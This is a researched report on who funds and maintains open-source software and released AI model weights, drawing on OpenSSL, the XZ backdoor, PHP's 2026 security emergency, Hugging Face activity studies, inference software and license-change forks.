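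On 24 April, Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Facebook, Intel and other companies joined the Core Infrastructure Initiative, a fund run by the Linux Foundation, and each promised at least $100,000 a year for three years. By the end of May the fund had agreed to pay for two full-time OpenSSL developers and to support an audit of the code. In a 2020 study comparing the project's records from before and after the bug, James Walden describes an almost moribund project that changed dramatically after the investment. He also warns against judging a recovery by the number of known vulnerabilities, since developers who look harder will find more of them.

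### XZ Utils and the helpful stranger

XZ Utils is a set of tools for compressing files, and nearly every Linux system includes it. For years Lasse Collin, a Finnish programmer, maintained it alone and without pay. Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs from public records how an attacker took over much of that job:

- **October 2021.** Someone using the name Jia Tan sends a small, harmless patch to the project's mailing list, and more follow.
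- **April to June 2022.** Other unfamiliar names complain that the project moves too slowly and press Collin to add a maintainer. Collin answers that XZ is an unpaid hobby project, mentions long-term mental health problems, and says that Tan may take a bigger role.
- **March 2023.** Tan, who can by now merge changes directly, publishes a release for the first time.
- **February 2024.** Tan hides malicious code in files that look like test data and publishes version 5.6.0. The download also contains a script, missing from the public code repository, that builds the hidden code into the finished library.
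- **March 2024.** Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, wonders why remote logins on a test machine take half a second longer than they should. Freund traces the delay to XZ and publishes the discovery on 29 March.

On certain Linux systems, the hidden code would have let anyone with the attacker's secret key run commands remotely. It had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora but not the stable versions that most servers use. Nobody has publicly established who Tan was. The same person or group probably invented the other names.

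OpenSSL had too few people to catch an honest mistake. XZ's only maintainer, Collin, needed help, and the one person who kept offering it was an attacker. The companies that shipped XZ in their products could have lent Collin an engineer for a few hours a week. A grant alone might not have prevented the attack, since he would still have needed to find a colleague and decide whether to trust them.

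### Measuring the work and the pay

Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou estimated what companies get from free software in *The Value of Open Source Software* (2024). They used inventories of the open-source packages inside companies' own programs and scans of public websites. They estimated how long each package would take to write from its number of lines, and priced that time at programmers' wages. Writing every package once would cost about $4.15 billion. If each company that uses a package had to write its own version, the total would be $8.8 trillion.

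The larger number is more than 2,000 times the smaller because so many companies use the same code. It doesn't measure what companies owe anyone, and it surely overestimates what they would pay if free software disappeared, because vendors would write each package once and sell it many times. The economists also found that 5% of the developers accounted for 96% of the value. This finding is more useful here because it means a great many companies would have a problem if a few of those developers stopped work.

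Surveys disagree about how many contributors are paid, mostly because they cover different groups. In a 2020 survey of about 1,200 contributors by the Linux Foundation and Harvard researchers, roughly half said their employers paid them to contribute. Respondents spent only about 2% of their contribution time on security. Tidelift, a company that paid maintainers on behalf of corporate users, surveyed more than 400 maintainers in 2024. Of these, 60% were unpaid, and 60% had quit a project or considered quitting. Tidelift had an interest in that result, and unhappy maintainers may have been more likely to answer. But the surveys are compatible with Corbet's figures, because the kernel is one enormous project and most maintainers look after small ones.

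Ouf and Hussein (2026), in *Open Source Is Not One Thing*, argue for keeping such cases apart. They sort free software into 14 types by who drives it, who governs it and who pays. The kernel belongs to a type in which staff from competing companies share the work. OpenSSL, curl (a tool for transferring data) and Log4j (a library for recording what a program does) belong to a type made up of projects that much other software relies on but that have few maintainers and little money. That description fits OpenSSL in 2014 better than it does today. The typology is provisional, but it gives good reason not to treat the kernel as typical.

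Companies nonetheless spend most of their open-source money as they do on the kernel, by paying their own people to work on it. GitHub, the Linux Foundation and Harvard researchers surveyed about 500 organisations in 2024 on their open-source spending. The organisations' own staff and contractors accounted for 86% of the value, and payments to projects and other outsiders for 14%. Companies can direct their own employees to the features they need. A maintainer like Collin, whom no company employs to do the work, has to rely on the 14%.

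### What the funds have bought

Since Heartbleed, several funds have tried to reach such projects.

| Fund | Who pays | What came before it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Core Infrastructure Initiative (2014) | Technology companies | Heartbleed |
| PHP Foundation (2021) | Companies, individuals and grants | A leading PHP developer moved to other work |
| Alpha-Omega (2022) | Microsoft and Google at first, then others too | Log4Shell, a severe flaw in Log4j |
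| Sovereign Tech Agency (2022) | The German government | No single failure |

The Core Infrastructure Initiative helped OpenSSL but had not helped Log4j by December 2021, when the discovery of the Log4Shell vulnerability led companies worldwide to search for copies of the volunteer-maintained library. By then, the Open Source Security Foundation had replaced the initiative. The German agency tries to act earlier, and had put more than €20 million into about 60 projects by the end of 2024.

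Funds usually report what they paid for, such as audits, repairs and developers' time. These reports can't show what would have happened without the money, particularly when a fund picks projects that seem able to use it. PHP's recent history is more informative, because the project received public money and corporate grants and had a serious failure, all within two years.

### The PHP emergency of October 2026

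PHP is a programming language that may run up to 70% of websites. The PHP Foundation, the non-profit that supports it, had one full-time employee and 14 mostly part-time contractors in October 2026, according to Reuters' *PHP foundation 'under-funded' with one full-time staff member, director says* (2026). The foundation asks its corporate members for between $12,000 and $100,000 a year. The web infrastructure company bunny.net became a sponsor in June at the lowest level, and its $12,000 would pay an experienced developer for about a month. Barron (2026) writes in *Meet bunny.net* that PHP powers a large share of the traffic the company handles.

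Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency commissioned PHP's first outside security audit in years (PHP Foundation, *PHP Core Security Audit Results*, 2025). The French firm Quarkslab carried it out in 2024 and found 27 vulnerabilities (heise online, *PHP security check uncovers critical vulnerabilities*). While fixing one of them, a developer paid by the foundation noticed signs of a more serious one. If a web request reached its memory limit at the wrong moment, PHP could leave half-finished data behind and later treat it as valid. An attacker might be able to use that to run code on the server, though nobody could yet show how.

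In *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), the foundation describes what followed. The security team worked out several repairs, but each risked breaking existing programs, giving attackers a new way to crash servers, or requiring many add-on developers to change their code. The team made decisions by consensus, and its members could not agree. Few developers understood that part of PHP, and they had other work, so the repair stalled and restarted for months. The foundation calls the delay "a structural failure" and blames both the way the team made decisions and its lack of resources.

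More help arrived in 2026, some months before the emergency. In May the PHP Foundation (2026) announced that Alpha-Omega would pay for a new security team. Laravel News' *The PHP Foundation Launches an Ecosystem Security Team* describes the team leader's job as full-time for six months. Two more developers joined the security work in July and September. Meanwhile, OpenAI admitted PHP to a programme for finding and fixing flaws in open-source software, and the security firm Calif began an audit through the programme on 30 July. On 11 August a Calif researcher showed how to take over a server through the memory flaw. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying fault that day, and the security company Wiz sent another report on 24 August.

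The security staff then made the repair their top priority. Several people worked on it full time and eventually around the clock. The foundation says this would have been impossible without its funding. Such claims help it raise money, but this one is easy to believe because so few people were available.

The team planned to publish the repair, and one for a related flaw, on 22 October. Word leaked two days early, and Calif then accidentally published a video of its attack (Constantin 2026, *A structural failure*). PHP brought the release forward to 21 October. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline that day.

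The team had only a suspicion for about two years, and then ten weeks passed between a working attack and a published repair. More money in 2024 might have shortened the delay, but it would not have settled the argument about which repair to choose. The team has since started to change its rules so a majority can decide.

On 23 October, PHP announced a third flaw but left the fix for a routine release because the flaw required an unusual combination of settings, Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP flags a third PHP2Shell flaw and skips the emergency fix*. In November, PHP fixed seven more critical flaws, one of which resulted from an incomplete October fix, according to Arghire (2026) in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*.

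### Whether AI lightens the load

AI-assisted research exposed a danger that had been in PHP for a decade, and the project's maintainers use AI themselves, but AI has also given them more work. In *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*, Daubois (2026) writes that AI has made security reports much easier to write, and that ruling out a false report takes as long as confirming a real one. Between 1 July and mid-October, the team published 15 vulnerabilities and closed 106 other reports because they were duplicates, described no real vulnerability or could not be reproduced, and it still had a backlog.

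OpenAI gives the team access to a restricted model that tests whether a reported attack works and groups reports with the same cause. People still judge every report and write or review every patch. Elizabeth Barron, the foundation's director, told Reuters that proposed changes to PHP have also nearly doubled in a year, while the number of contributors has not.

Some of this extra work needed doing anyway, because a genuine flaw is dangerous whether or not anyone reports it, and attackers can use AI to look for it too. False reports only waste maintainers' time, and other projects have struggled with them. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, stopped paying for bug reports in January 2026 after a flood of poor ones written with AI. AI has so far made more work for PHP's maintainers than it has saved them, because it has reduced the effort of finding possible faults much faster than the effort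 of deciding what to do about them. That could change if maintainers come to trust AI with more of the decisions and repairs.

### Do companies sustain free software or freeload on it?

The Linux kernel is good evidence that companies can sustain shared software that they depend on. Competing companies have paid for most of its development for many years, without being required to contribute to a common fund. OpenSSL is equally good evidence that such companies can also freeload. It received barely enough in donations to buy a laptop while similar companies relied on it, including Google and Intel, which also paid for kernel development.

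Whether a piece of work gets funded seems to depend on whether one company gains enough from it to pay for it alone. Intel gets most of the benefit from making Linux run well on Intel's chips. Safer memory handling in PHP helps millions of websites a little, so each owner can reasonably hope that somebody else will pay. The economist Mancur Olson described this problem in 1965, arguing that a large group may fail to provide something all its members want unless one of them gains enough to provide it alone.

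Using free software doesn't wear it out, so it is fine for most companies to contribute nothing as long as somebody maintains it. "Freeloading" is a fair complaint when large users bring a project more bug reports, demands and attackers but no additional maintainers. PHP fits that description fairly well, as did XZ before 2024.

A failure makes the missing work visible and gives companies a reason to act together, as they did within weeks of Heartbleed. PHP is a partial exception, since the German audit and the Alpha-Omega grant both came before the emergency, but the repair became urgent only once there was a working attack. If released model weights follow this record, maintenance will go to the parts that paying users depend on, and neglected parts will mostly get money after something has gone wrong.

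## Who maintains model weights after release?

Hugging Face gives every model a page with a file history and a discussion tab, much as GitHub does for a program. These records show how many people help maintain a model after its release, and for how long.

### Most discussion ends within weeks

Choksi, Mandel and Benthall (2025), in *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models*, collected public records from May 2022 to December 2024 for 1,122,334 models. Only 94,997, or 8.5%, had any comment or pull request. On those, activity lasted 43 days on average and involved about two people, who each left one or two messages. The 43-day average overstates sustained activity, because a single late comment or a visit from an automated account extends the period.

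Models that people discussed for at least 100 days did only a little better. The number of comments and participants fell steeply over about the first 50 days, then stayed low.

The decline was steeper in larger communities. The researchers used Kendall's tau to measure the trend for models with ten or more contributors. This statistic compares activity in every pair of weeks and ranges from 1 (activity always rose) to −1 (activity always fell). Models with more than 100 contributors consistently scored below −0.3.

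Choksi and colleagues see this as the reverse of free software, where popular projects usually last longer. The contrast is probably real but smaller than it looks. Tau doesn't measure how far activity falls, so heavy activity at launch doesn't lower the score by itself. But a small model may get one comment this week and none the next, and that noise can hide a decline that more data would reveal.

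### Communities that move from model to model

People were still interested in open models, but most of the activity had moved to newer releases. In the last three months of the data, users posted nearly nine times as many comments as in the first three, and developers released fifteen times as many models.

Choksi and colleagues call such groups nomadic. Their main example is the group around MLX, Apple's framework for running machine learning on its own chips. Models prepared for MLX usually carry a tag, which makes the group easy to follow. Comments jump when a model comes out, usually drop to nothing, and jump again at the next release. Many comments come from people who can't get the model to run on their computer, and a few regulars write a large share of the rest. The same pattern appears in groups interested in finance, art and role-playing.

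The researchers compare this to a free-software project suffering a hostile fork every 50 days. That comparison seems too dramatic, because a hostile fork follows a dispute and somebody has to take over the code. Moving to a new model is more like buying a new phone, though it does affect maintenance. Knowledge of how to run models on a Mac carries over to the next release, but knowledge of one model's faults mostly doesn't, and few people stay to address them.

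Geneformer, which analyses gene activity in single cells, is an exception. One person maintains it on behalf of a group of researchers. Users asked for the original data and the code to reproduce the published analyses, and the maintainer answered. Outsiders' pull requests included substantial technical work, whereas those on most models are small documentation edits. Choksi and colleagues ranked models by adding up each week's contributors, which favours models whose contributors keep returning. Geneformer was the only leading model in that ranking with both an open training process and no restrictions on use.

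Openness may explain why people stayed, but they may also have stayed because a biologist can't replace Geneformer with a newer chatbot, or because academics get credit for this kind of work through their papers. One case isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

Whisper-large-v2, OpenAI's speech recognition model, was also among the leaders, for a different reason. One Hugging Face employee wrote 29% of the comments, mostly answering technical questions. Hugging Face, which hosts the weights OpenAI published, was therefore paying for much of the user support.

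### What people change on a model's page

An older study looked at file changes instead of discussion. Castaño, Franch and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing the Evolution and Maintenance of ML Models on Hugging Face*, examined more than 380,000 models in November 2023. A neural network sorted 2.76 million commits, or saved changes, by the messages attached to them:

| Type of change | Example | Share of commits |
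| --- | --- | --- |
| Perfective | Updating the readme or the tokeniser file | 89.3% |
| Adaptive | Adding the weights in another format | 6.1% |
| Corrective | Fixing a bug in the example code | 2.46% |

The remaining commits fell into more than one class or none. The first row probably includes some corrections, since a message such as "update pytorch_model.bin" doesn't show why somebody replaced the weights. Even so, bug fixing was clearly a small part of the activity.

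The median model had three commits, and the median gap between commits was 27 minutes, so much of the recorded "maintenance" was people finishing an upload. High commit counts can be equally misleading, because some training programs save a new copy of the weights after every step. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024) found 524,419 changes to the weight files of 52,227 models, or about ten per model, but this count is hard to interpret because it includes both repairs and snapshots from unfinished training runs.

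Castaño and colleagues also divided the models into two groups by how often and how recently people had worked on them. The high-maintenance group, 16.4% of the models, averaged 11,390 downloads per model, compared with 241 for the others. Higher maintenance was therefore associated with more downloads, although the figures don't show which came first. Even the high-maintenance models averaged only 1.5 authors.

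One of the most frequent authors was a bot called SFconvertbot, which offers model owners a copy of their weights in the safetensors format. Unlike the older PyTorch format, safetensors can't run hidden code when somebody loads the file. Converting the weights is useful security work, and Hugging Face could do it centrally for owners who might never have done it themselves.

A model's Hugging Face page shows only part of its upkeep. Many developers keep their code on GitHub, and *On the synchronization between Hugging Face pre-trained language models* (2025) describes how work on a single model is split between the two sites. Users also talk on Discord and Reddit. EleutherAI, a research group with many outside contributors, coordinates them on Discord and uses Hugging Face mainly to store weights. Little activity on a model's page is good evidence that few outsiders are working on the weights,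 which is unsurprising given how hard weights are to repair. It is much weaker evidence about the upkeep of the software and supporting files needed to run them.

### The programs that run the weights

Inference software, the ordinary code that runs the weights, needs constant work. A model with a new attention mechanism needs new code, and every family of chips needs its own fast arithmetic routines. Two of the most widely used programs are llama.cpp, mainly for personal computers, and vLLM, mainly for servers with many users.

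Georgi Gerganov, a Bulgarian programmer, released llama.cpp in March 2023, soon after Meta's first LLaMA model. According to the original readme, the program was "hacked in an evening" and might not work (quoted in Willison, 2026, *ggml.ai joins Hugging Face to ensure the long-term progress of Local AI*). It now powers several popular applications for running models at home, such as Ollama, LM Studio and Jan, according to Sun (2026) in *Transformers now runs llama.cpp quants*.

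Gerganov founded a small company, ggml.ai, with investors' money in 2023. On 20 February 2026, he and his team moved to Hugging Face, which already employed two of the project's core contributors. In its announcement, *GGML and llama.cpp join HF* (2026), Hugging Face promised long-term resources while the team kept working on llama.cpp full time. One maintainer gives a personal account of the move in *GGML and llama.cpp join Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face handles legal, financial and hiring matters so that the maintainers can write code. Free-software foundations do similar work for their projects, but Hugging Face is a business and can be sold.

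In September, Hugging Face agreed to be bought by Nvidia for $12.93 billion, according to Huang's *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026). Gerganov says that Nvidia's engineers had already contributed code to llama.cpp for more than a year and that the company had supplied hardware for testing. But llama.cpp also runs on competitors' chips, which Nvidia has less reason to support. Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, promises that Hugging Face will go on supporting other companies' hardware. The US Justice Department is asking whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI, according to Stan's *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (2026). The companies still hope to complete the deal in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026).

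vLLM came out of a laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023. Its first advantage was better use of memory. A server has to keep a record of every conversation in progress, and earlier programs set aside one long stretch of memory for each, much of which stayed empty. vLLM divides the memory into small blocks and hands them out as a conversation grows, so that the same chip can serve more people.

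Companies that sell hosting, chips or support now do much of the work on vLLM. Red Hat bought Neural Magic, one of the main contributors, and sells a supported version of vLLM. Engineers from Nvidia, AMD, Intel and other companies contribute code for their own products. The PyTorch Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, has hosted the project since 2025. Several of vLLM's creators started a company, Inferact, which raised $150 million in January 2026.

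This arrangement looks much like the Linux kernel's, and some of the employers are the same. AMD, for example, needs both Linux and popular models to run well on its chips.

### Compressed copies and file formats

Most people don't have enough memory to run a large model at full precision, so they download a compressed, or quantised, copy. A simple method divides the weights into blocks of 32 and stores one scale for each block. Each weight then becomes a whole number between −8 and 7, which takes four bits rather than the usual sixteen. If the scale is 0.1, a weight of 0.33 becomes 3, and the program reads it back as 0.3. Including the scales, each weight takes about 4.5 bits, so a model with 30 billion weights shrinks from 60 gigabytes to about 17. The rounding makes the output slightly worse, so careful publishers store the most sensitive weights more precisely.

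Compressed copies are a large part of what people download. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, had access to Hugging Face's complete download records from June 2020 to August 2025, and counted no more than one download per user per day. For models created in the last year of that period, these were the shares of some leading publishers:

| Publisher | What it mostly publishes | Share of downloads |
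| --- | --- | --- |
| lmstudio-community | Compressed copies of other developers' models | 16.4% |
| DeepSeek | Its own models | 9.6% |
| comfy | Repackaged models for making images and video | 5.4% |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | Its own models | 4.6% |
| mlx-community | Copies converted for Apple's chips | 2.6% |

Companies do some of the repackaging, though the names suggest volunteers. The company behind LM Studio runs the first account, and the company behind ComfyUI, a program for generating images, runs comfy. Each wants new models to work in its program as soon as possible. LM Studio also directs its users to its own copies, which presumably accounts for much of that 16.4%. The MLX group is closer to a volunteer community.

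File formats need maintainers too. llama.cpp's format, GGUF, stores the compressed weights, the tokeniser and the chat template in a single file. When the team introduced it in August 2023, new versions of llama.cpp stopped reading the previous format, and somebody had to convert or replace every old file that people still wanted to use. Such breaks are more disruptive now that many applications rely on the program. EconoTimes' *Hugging Face team releases llama.cpp with firmer version rules* (2026) reports that the team released version 1.0.0 on 13 November 2026 and promised to mark incompatible changes more clearly.

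### Corrected templates and tokenisers

Some faults that look like a bad model are mistakes in the small files around the weights. After Microsoft published Phi-4 on Hugging Face in January 2025, Unsloth, a start-up that makes free software for fine-tuning, found that the tokeniser's settings named the wrong token as the end of an answer. A program that followed those settings might keep generating text after the model had finished. The chat template also wrongly opened a new reply when the program hadn't asked for one.

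Unsloth published corrected copies within days, and Microsoft then made the same corrections to its own files. Neither company changed the weights. Unsloth acted partly out of self-interest, since someone who fine-tunes a model with its software and gets endless rambling may well blame the software.

Gerganov thinks problems like these are common. In comments that Willison (2026) reproduced in March, he said that people who run coding assistants on their own computers mostly have trouble with chat templates and the way programs assemble prompts. Different groups develop each part, so whatever a user sees is "with very high probability still broken in some subtle way". Gerganov knows these faults as well as anyone, but he was talking about coding assistants, which strain templates more than ordinary chat does.

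A correction also has to reach people who have already downloaded the model. Someone with Phi-4 in its original form could fix it by replacing a small text file. A GGUF copy contained the faulty template, so anyone with one had to download the whole file again or tell the program running the model to use a different template.

### New versions from the developer

Only the developer routinely repairs the weights themselves, usually by publishing a new version. In June 2025, Mistral released Small 3.2, an update to a model that sometimes repeated itself endlessly. On Mistral's own set of difficult prompts, the rate of endless answers fell from 2.11% to 1.29%. The update also improved the model's ability to follow instructions and use tools. DeepSeek's V3.1-Terminus similarly combined repairs with improvements.

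Developers have commercial reasons for these updates. Hugging Face (2026) argues in its spring review of the platform that DeepSeek's run of releases kept it competitive, and that developers who stop updating their models lose users quickly to those who continue. Mistral and DeepSeek also sell access to their models, so a repair helps their paying customers.

Open-weight developers seldom repair an old version for people who want to stay on it. In free software, such repair is a well-established business. Red Hat, for example, supports each major version of its Linux system for ten years, adding security fixes without forcing customers to accept every other change.

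That service would be harder to sell for weights. Red Hat can spread the cost of a fix over thousands of customers who run nearly identical code, but every fine-tuned model would need its own repair.

### When abandonment matters

For many people, it doesn't matter whether anyone maintains old weights. Someone who uses a model on a laptop to summarise documents can download a better one next month, often by picking a new name from a menu. Choksi and colleagues point out that developers have little reason to spend computing power on old weights when they could put it into a better model. Most users would probably also prefer a better model to an updated old one.

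With the same software and settings, an abandoned model works as well as it did at release, although its knowledge of the world becomes dated. Problems arise when the surrounding software changes or somebody finds a fault.

Researchers are often happy for a model to stay unchanged, because they need to repeat old experiments. Closed models pose a greater risk to them, because the provider can end access. In March 2023, OpenAI gave users three days' notice that it was ending access to Codex, its programming model, which had featured in about a hundred papers. It backed down after complaints. Nobody can withdraw downloaded weights, so researchers mainly need inference software to keep supporting old architectures.

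Companies in regulated fields can't switch so easily. In the United States, the maker of a diagnostic program may need new clearance from the Food and Drug Administration after a significant change, and replacing the underlying model would often count as one. If someone discovers a fault in the old model, the company has to either repair it alone or pay for new tests and paperwork.

Products built on one version face a milder form of the same problem. Alibaba's Qwen family alone has more than 113,000 derivative models, by Hugging Face's count. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that developers who build on open weights inherit their flaws, such as weaknesses attackers can exploit. A company may have fine-tuned a model on its customers' questions and spent months adjusting prompts for it. Moving to a better model means repeating some of that work, and the new model may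 fail on cases the old one handled well.

Nobody seems to know how many products depend on abandoned models. Models from before 2023 still get a disproportionate number of downloads, but Longpre and colleagues attribute most of them to automated software. For example, vLLM's tests kept downloading OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022 that hardly anyone uses. To remove this noise, the researchers counted only downloads made within a year of a model's creation. This filter is sensible for measuring popularity, but it also excludes downloads by real users of old models. Even without the filter, a company that downloaded a model once in 2024 and has run it every day since would count as a single download.

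### Does upkeep follow paying users?

The free-software record suggested that maintenance would go to the parts paying users depend on. For released models, this is about half right.

| Work | Who does most of it | What they get from it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inference software | Staff of Hugging Face, Red Hat, Inferact and chip makers, along with volunteers | Sales of chips, hosting and support |
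| Compressed copies | LM Studio, Comfy, Unsloth and volunteers | Users for their own programs |
| Templates and tokenisers | Unsloth, inference teams and the model's developer | Fewer faults that users blame on them |
| New versions of the weights | The developer | Customers and a better reputation |
| Old versions of the weights | Almost nobody | Very little |

Most of this work helps people who pay nothing, since tools such as LM Studio and llama.cpp are free to use. Companies fund the upkeep because they sell something else that is worth more when open models run well. A business with a profitable product built on a two-year-old model may still find that nobody is maintaining that model. Such businesses could pay for repairs, but they can't easily share the cost, and the developer would rather sell them the next version.

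Popularity is also a poor guide to how much upkeep a model gets. Hugging Face's spring review says that 200 models account for 49.6% of downloads. This figure is often quoted, but it is probably a mistake. Longpre and colleagues, who include all four of the review's writers, give the same percentage for 2,875 models, which they found by taking the 200 most popular in each of 265 weeks. That is still less than 0.2% of the models on the site, but the larger count suggests that the most popular models change often, so a model with millions of users one year can have no one maintaining it the next.

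The other half of the prediction was that neglected parts would get money after something went wrong. This hasn't really been tested so far, because no failure of a released model has led to anything like the fund that followed Heartbleed. llama.cpp and vLLM attracted money before any such failure, from investors and employers who expected the use of open models to grow. Old weights have no such backers, so they are the most likely to have nobody in charge if a serious fault appears.

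## What happens when the company in control changes its terms or stops releasing?

The developer of an open model may stop maintaining a version that another company has built on. It may also stop giving away its new work, or attach stricter terms to it. Several software companies did this to popular open-source programs from the late 2010s onwards, and in some cases users and competitors took over the code.

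### Why companies tighten their licences

Three of the best-known cases involve programs that large websites depend on. Elasticsearch searches big collections of text, Terraform sets up servers from written instructions, and Redis keeps frequently used data in memory so a site can fetch it quickly. Each had a single company in control, which gave the program away and made money from hosting, support or extra features.

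Cloud companies could sell hosting too. Amazon could run Elasticsearch for its existing customers without paying Elastic, which had written nearly all of it. In *Power Dynamics, Rug Pulls, and Other Corporate Impacts on OSS Sustainability* (2025), Dawn Foster of CHAOSS, a Linux Foundation project that measures the health of open-source communities, notes that people often cite cloud providers as the cause of relicensing. CHAOSS's *What Happens to Relicensed Open Source Projects and Their Forks?* (2025) puts more weight on investors, who want a better return when the economy is weak.

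It isn't clear that relicensing helps companies financially. In 2024 Rachel Stephens, an analyst at RedMonk, compared several companies' results before and after they changed their licenses and found no obvious benefit.

A company can change the licence only for later versions, and it needs the right to publish other people's contributions under the new terms. Many companies obtain that right through a contributor licence agreement, which outsiders must accept before the company will take their code. Linux kernel developers don't sign such an agreement, and their "Signed-off-by" lines only certify that they may submit the code under the kernel's existing licence.

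Such an agreement mattered for Terraform because its old licence, the Mozilla Public License, requires modified files to stay under the same terms. Redis had a permissive licence, which already let anyone put the code into a product with stricter terms.

The new licences were aimed mainly at competitors. Elastic and Redis adopted the Server Side Public License as one of two options. It requires a company that sells the program as a service to publish the other software it uses to run that service, which no large cloud company wants to do. HashiCorp, the company behind Terraform, chose a version of the Business Source License that forbids competing commercial offerings but makes each release open source after four years. The Open Source Initiative accepts neither licence as open source.

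### Three programs and their forks

Elastic changed its licence in February 2021, and about ten weeks later Amazon published a fork called OpenSearch so it could keep selling its search service. HashiCorp changed Terraform's licence in August 2023, and within a month companies that relied on Terraform had launched a fork called OpenTofu. Redis changed its licence in March 2024, although it had promised in 2018 that the program would always keep the old one. Valkey, a fork by people who already worked on Redis, appeared eight days later.

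The table combines figures from CHAOSS, Foster and a conference talk by Walli, Foster and colleagues, in *Forked Communities*. Regular contributors are people with at least five commits in the period, or ten for Elasticsearch and OpenSearch, so the first column slightly undercounts them compared with the others.

| | Elasticsearch and OpenSearch | Terraform and OpenTofu | Redis and Valkey |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
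| Regular outside contributors in the year before the change | 3 | 2 | 12 |
| Who started the fork | Amazon | Companies that used Terraform | Redis contributors, with their employers' support |
| Fork's regular contributors in its first year | 9, of whom 7 worked for Amazon | 31 at 11 companies | 52 at 13 companies |
| Experience of the original code | New to it | New to it | 22 had worked on Redis |
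| Owner of the fork at launch | Amazon | Linux Foundation | Linux Foundation |

Elastic lost almost no contributors when it changed its licence, because it had few from outside the company. In the year before the change, 67 employees accounted for more than 96% of the lines added and deleted, and the figures were similar the year after. Terraform's development was similarly unaffected by its licence change. In both cases the change caused problems for users, who had to accept the new terms or move to other software.

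Redis had much more outside work to lose. In the year before the change, twelve regular contributors from other companies made 54% of the commits, and six Redis employees made 28%. But the employees' commits were larger and made up more than 74% of the lines added and deleted. In the six months after the change, Redis had no outside contributor with five or more commits. Its fork, Valkey, had 29 contributors with at least that many, from 10 companies including Amazon, Tencent, Huawei, Ericsson and Google, and 18 of them had come from Redis.

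Six months later, Valkey's total had risen to 52, but the number who had worked on Redis had risen by only four. Experienced contributors got the fork started, and most of its later growth came from newcomers.

### What a successful fork needed

All three forks started from a complete working program under a licence that nobody could withdraw. The new teams could read the code, change it and test the result on ordinary computers. OpenTofu's developers had never contributed to Terraform, so experience with the original code evidently helps but is not essential.

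The forks also needed companies that would lose money without them. Amazon sold hosted search, and several of Valkey's backers sold hosted Redis. Spacelift, whose employees made over half of the changes to OpenTofu by lines of code, sells a service for managing what Terraform sets up. The same motive keeps engineers from Intel and AMD working on the Linux kernel.

Without that motive, relicensing may produce no popular fork. Foster's examples are the database MongoDB and the error-tracking program Sentry. After MongoDB tightened its licence in 2018, Amazon wrote its own database that accepts many of the same commands. Presumably few other companies earned enough from hosting Sentry to pay for a fork.

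A neutral owner seems to help too. OpenSearch belonged to Amazon for more than three years and attracted outsiders slowly, going from two regular outside contributors in its first year to six in its last under Amazon. OpenTofu and Valkey started at the Linux Foundation and had employees of many companies contributing from the beginning. But Valkey would probably have drawn a wide group anyway, because that group existed before the fork, and three cases are too few to separate the effects.

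A fork can succeed without replacing the original. Foster used stars and copies on GitHub as a rough measure of use and found that people still used both versions. The relicensed projects lost some users to the forks, particularly to OpenTofu and Valkey. CHAOSS cautioned in January 2025 that it was too early to say which projects would last.

Two of the companies have since gone back to an open licence. Elastic added the GNU Affero General Public License (AGPL) as an option in August 2024, and Redis did the same in May 2025. The AGPL is a copyleft licence that also covers online services, so a company that modifies the program and offers it over a network must give users the modified source code. Terraform, which IBM acquired along with HashiCorp in 2025, had not returned to an open licence by August 2025.

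These returns came too late to win back the forks. OpenSearch moved to the Linux Foundation less than three weeks after Elastic's announcement. OpenTofu joined the foundation's cloud computing group in April 2025, and Valkey released version 9.0 in October. OpenSearch and Valkey also keep permissive licences, which give cloud companies more freedom than the AGPL does.

### Withholding the next version

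A company can cut off its users without changing the licence. Perforce, which owns the server management program Puppet, stopped developing and releasing it in public. In January 2025, users responded with a fork, OpenVox, which they could build because they had the source code of the last public version.

Developers of open weights can do the same by withholding the weights of their next model. Alibaba did so on 16 November 2026 with Qwen4-Max, its new flagship. Customers can use the model through Alibaba's apps or pay $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*).

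Alibaba had published the weights of its top model only once before Qwen4, although Stan describes withholding them as a departure from earlier Qwen flagships. According to PyTorchKR's *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum, Qwen3.8-Max was the first Max model with published weights when it came out in August 2026. Three months later Alibaba returned to its older practice. It has promised to publish smaller Qwen4 models but has not mentioned the largest model's weights, which it may still release.

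People who run Qwen3.8-Max on their own machines can keep using it, but they miss the considerable improvement in Qwen4-Max. Both models have 2.4 trillion weights, but Qwen4-Max uses 71 billion of them for each token instead of 95 billion. It also needed 24–35% fewer tokens per task on Alibaba's own test of office work. Alibaba probably withheld the new weights for commercial reasons, since other companies can host a model whose weights are public, whereas anyone who wants Qwen4-Max has to buy it from Alibaba.

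Meta changed its position on open weights several times in 2026. It had published the weights of its Llama models since 2023, and many people treated it as the main American supporter of open weights. Its first Muse model was closed, which *Life After Llama* describes as a pivot away from the Llama strategy.

| Date in 2026 | Model | How Meta released it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April | Muse Spark | Closed |
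| 10 August | Muse Glimmer, 30 billion weights | Weights under Apache 2.0 |
| 2 September | Muse Spark 1.3, its strongest model at the time | No decision on the weights |
| 12 October | Muse Wonder, stronger still | Through Meta's programming interface and coding service |
| 15 October | Muse Spark Open, 816 billion weights | Weights under Meta's own licence |

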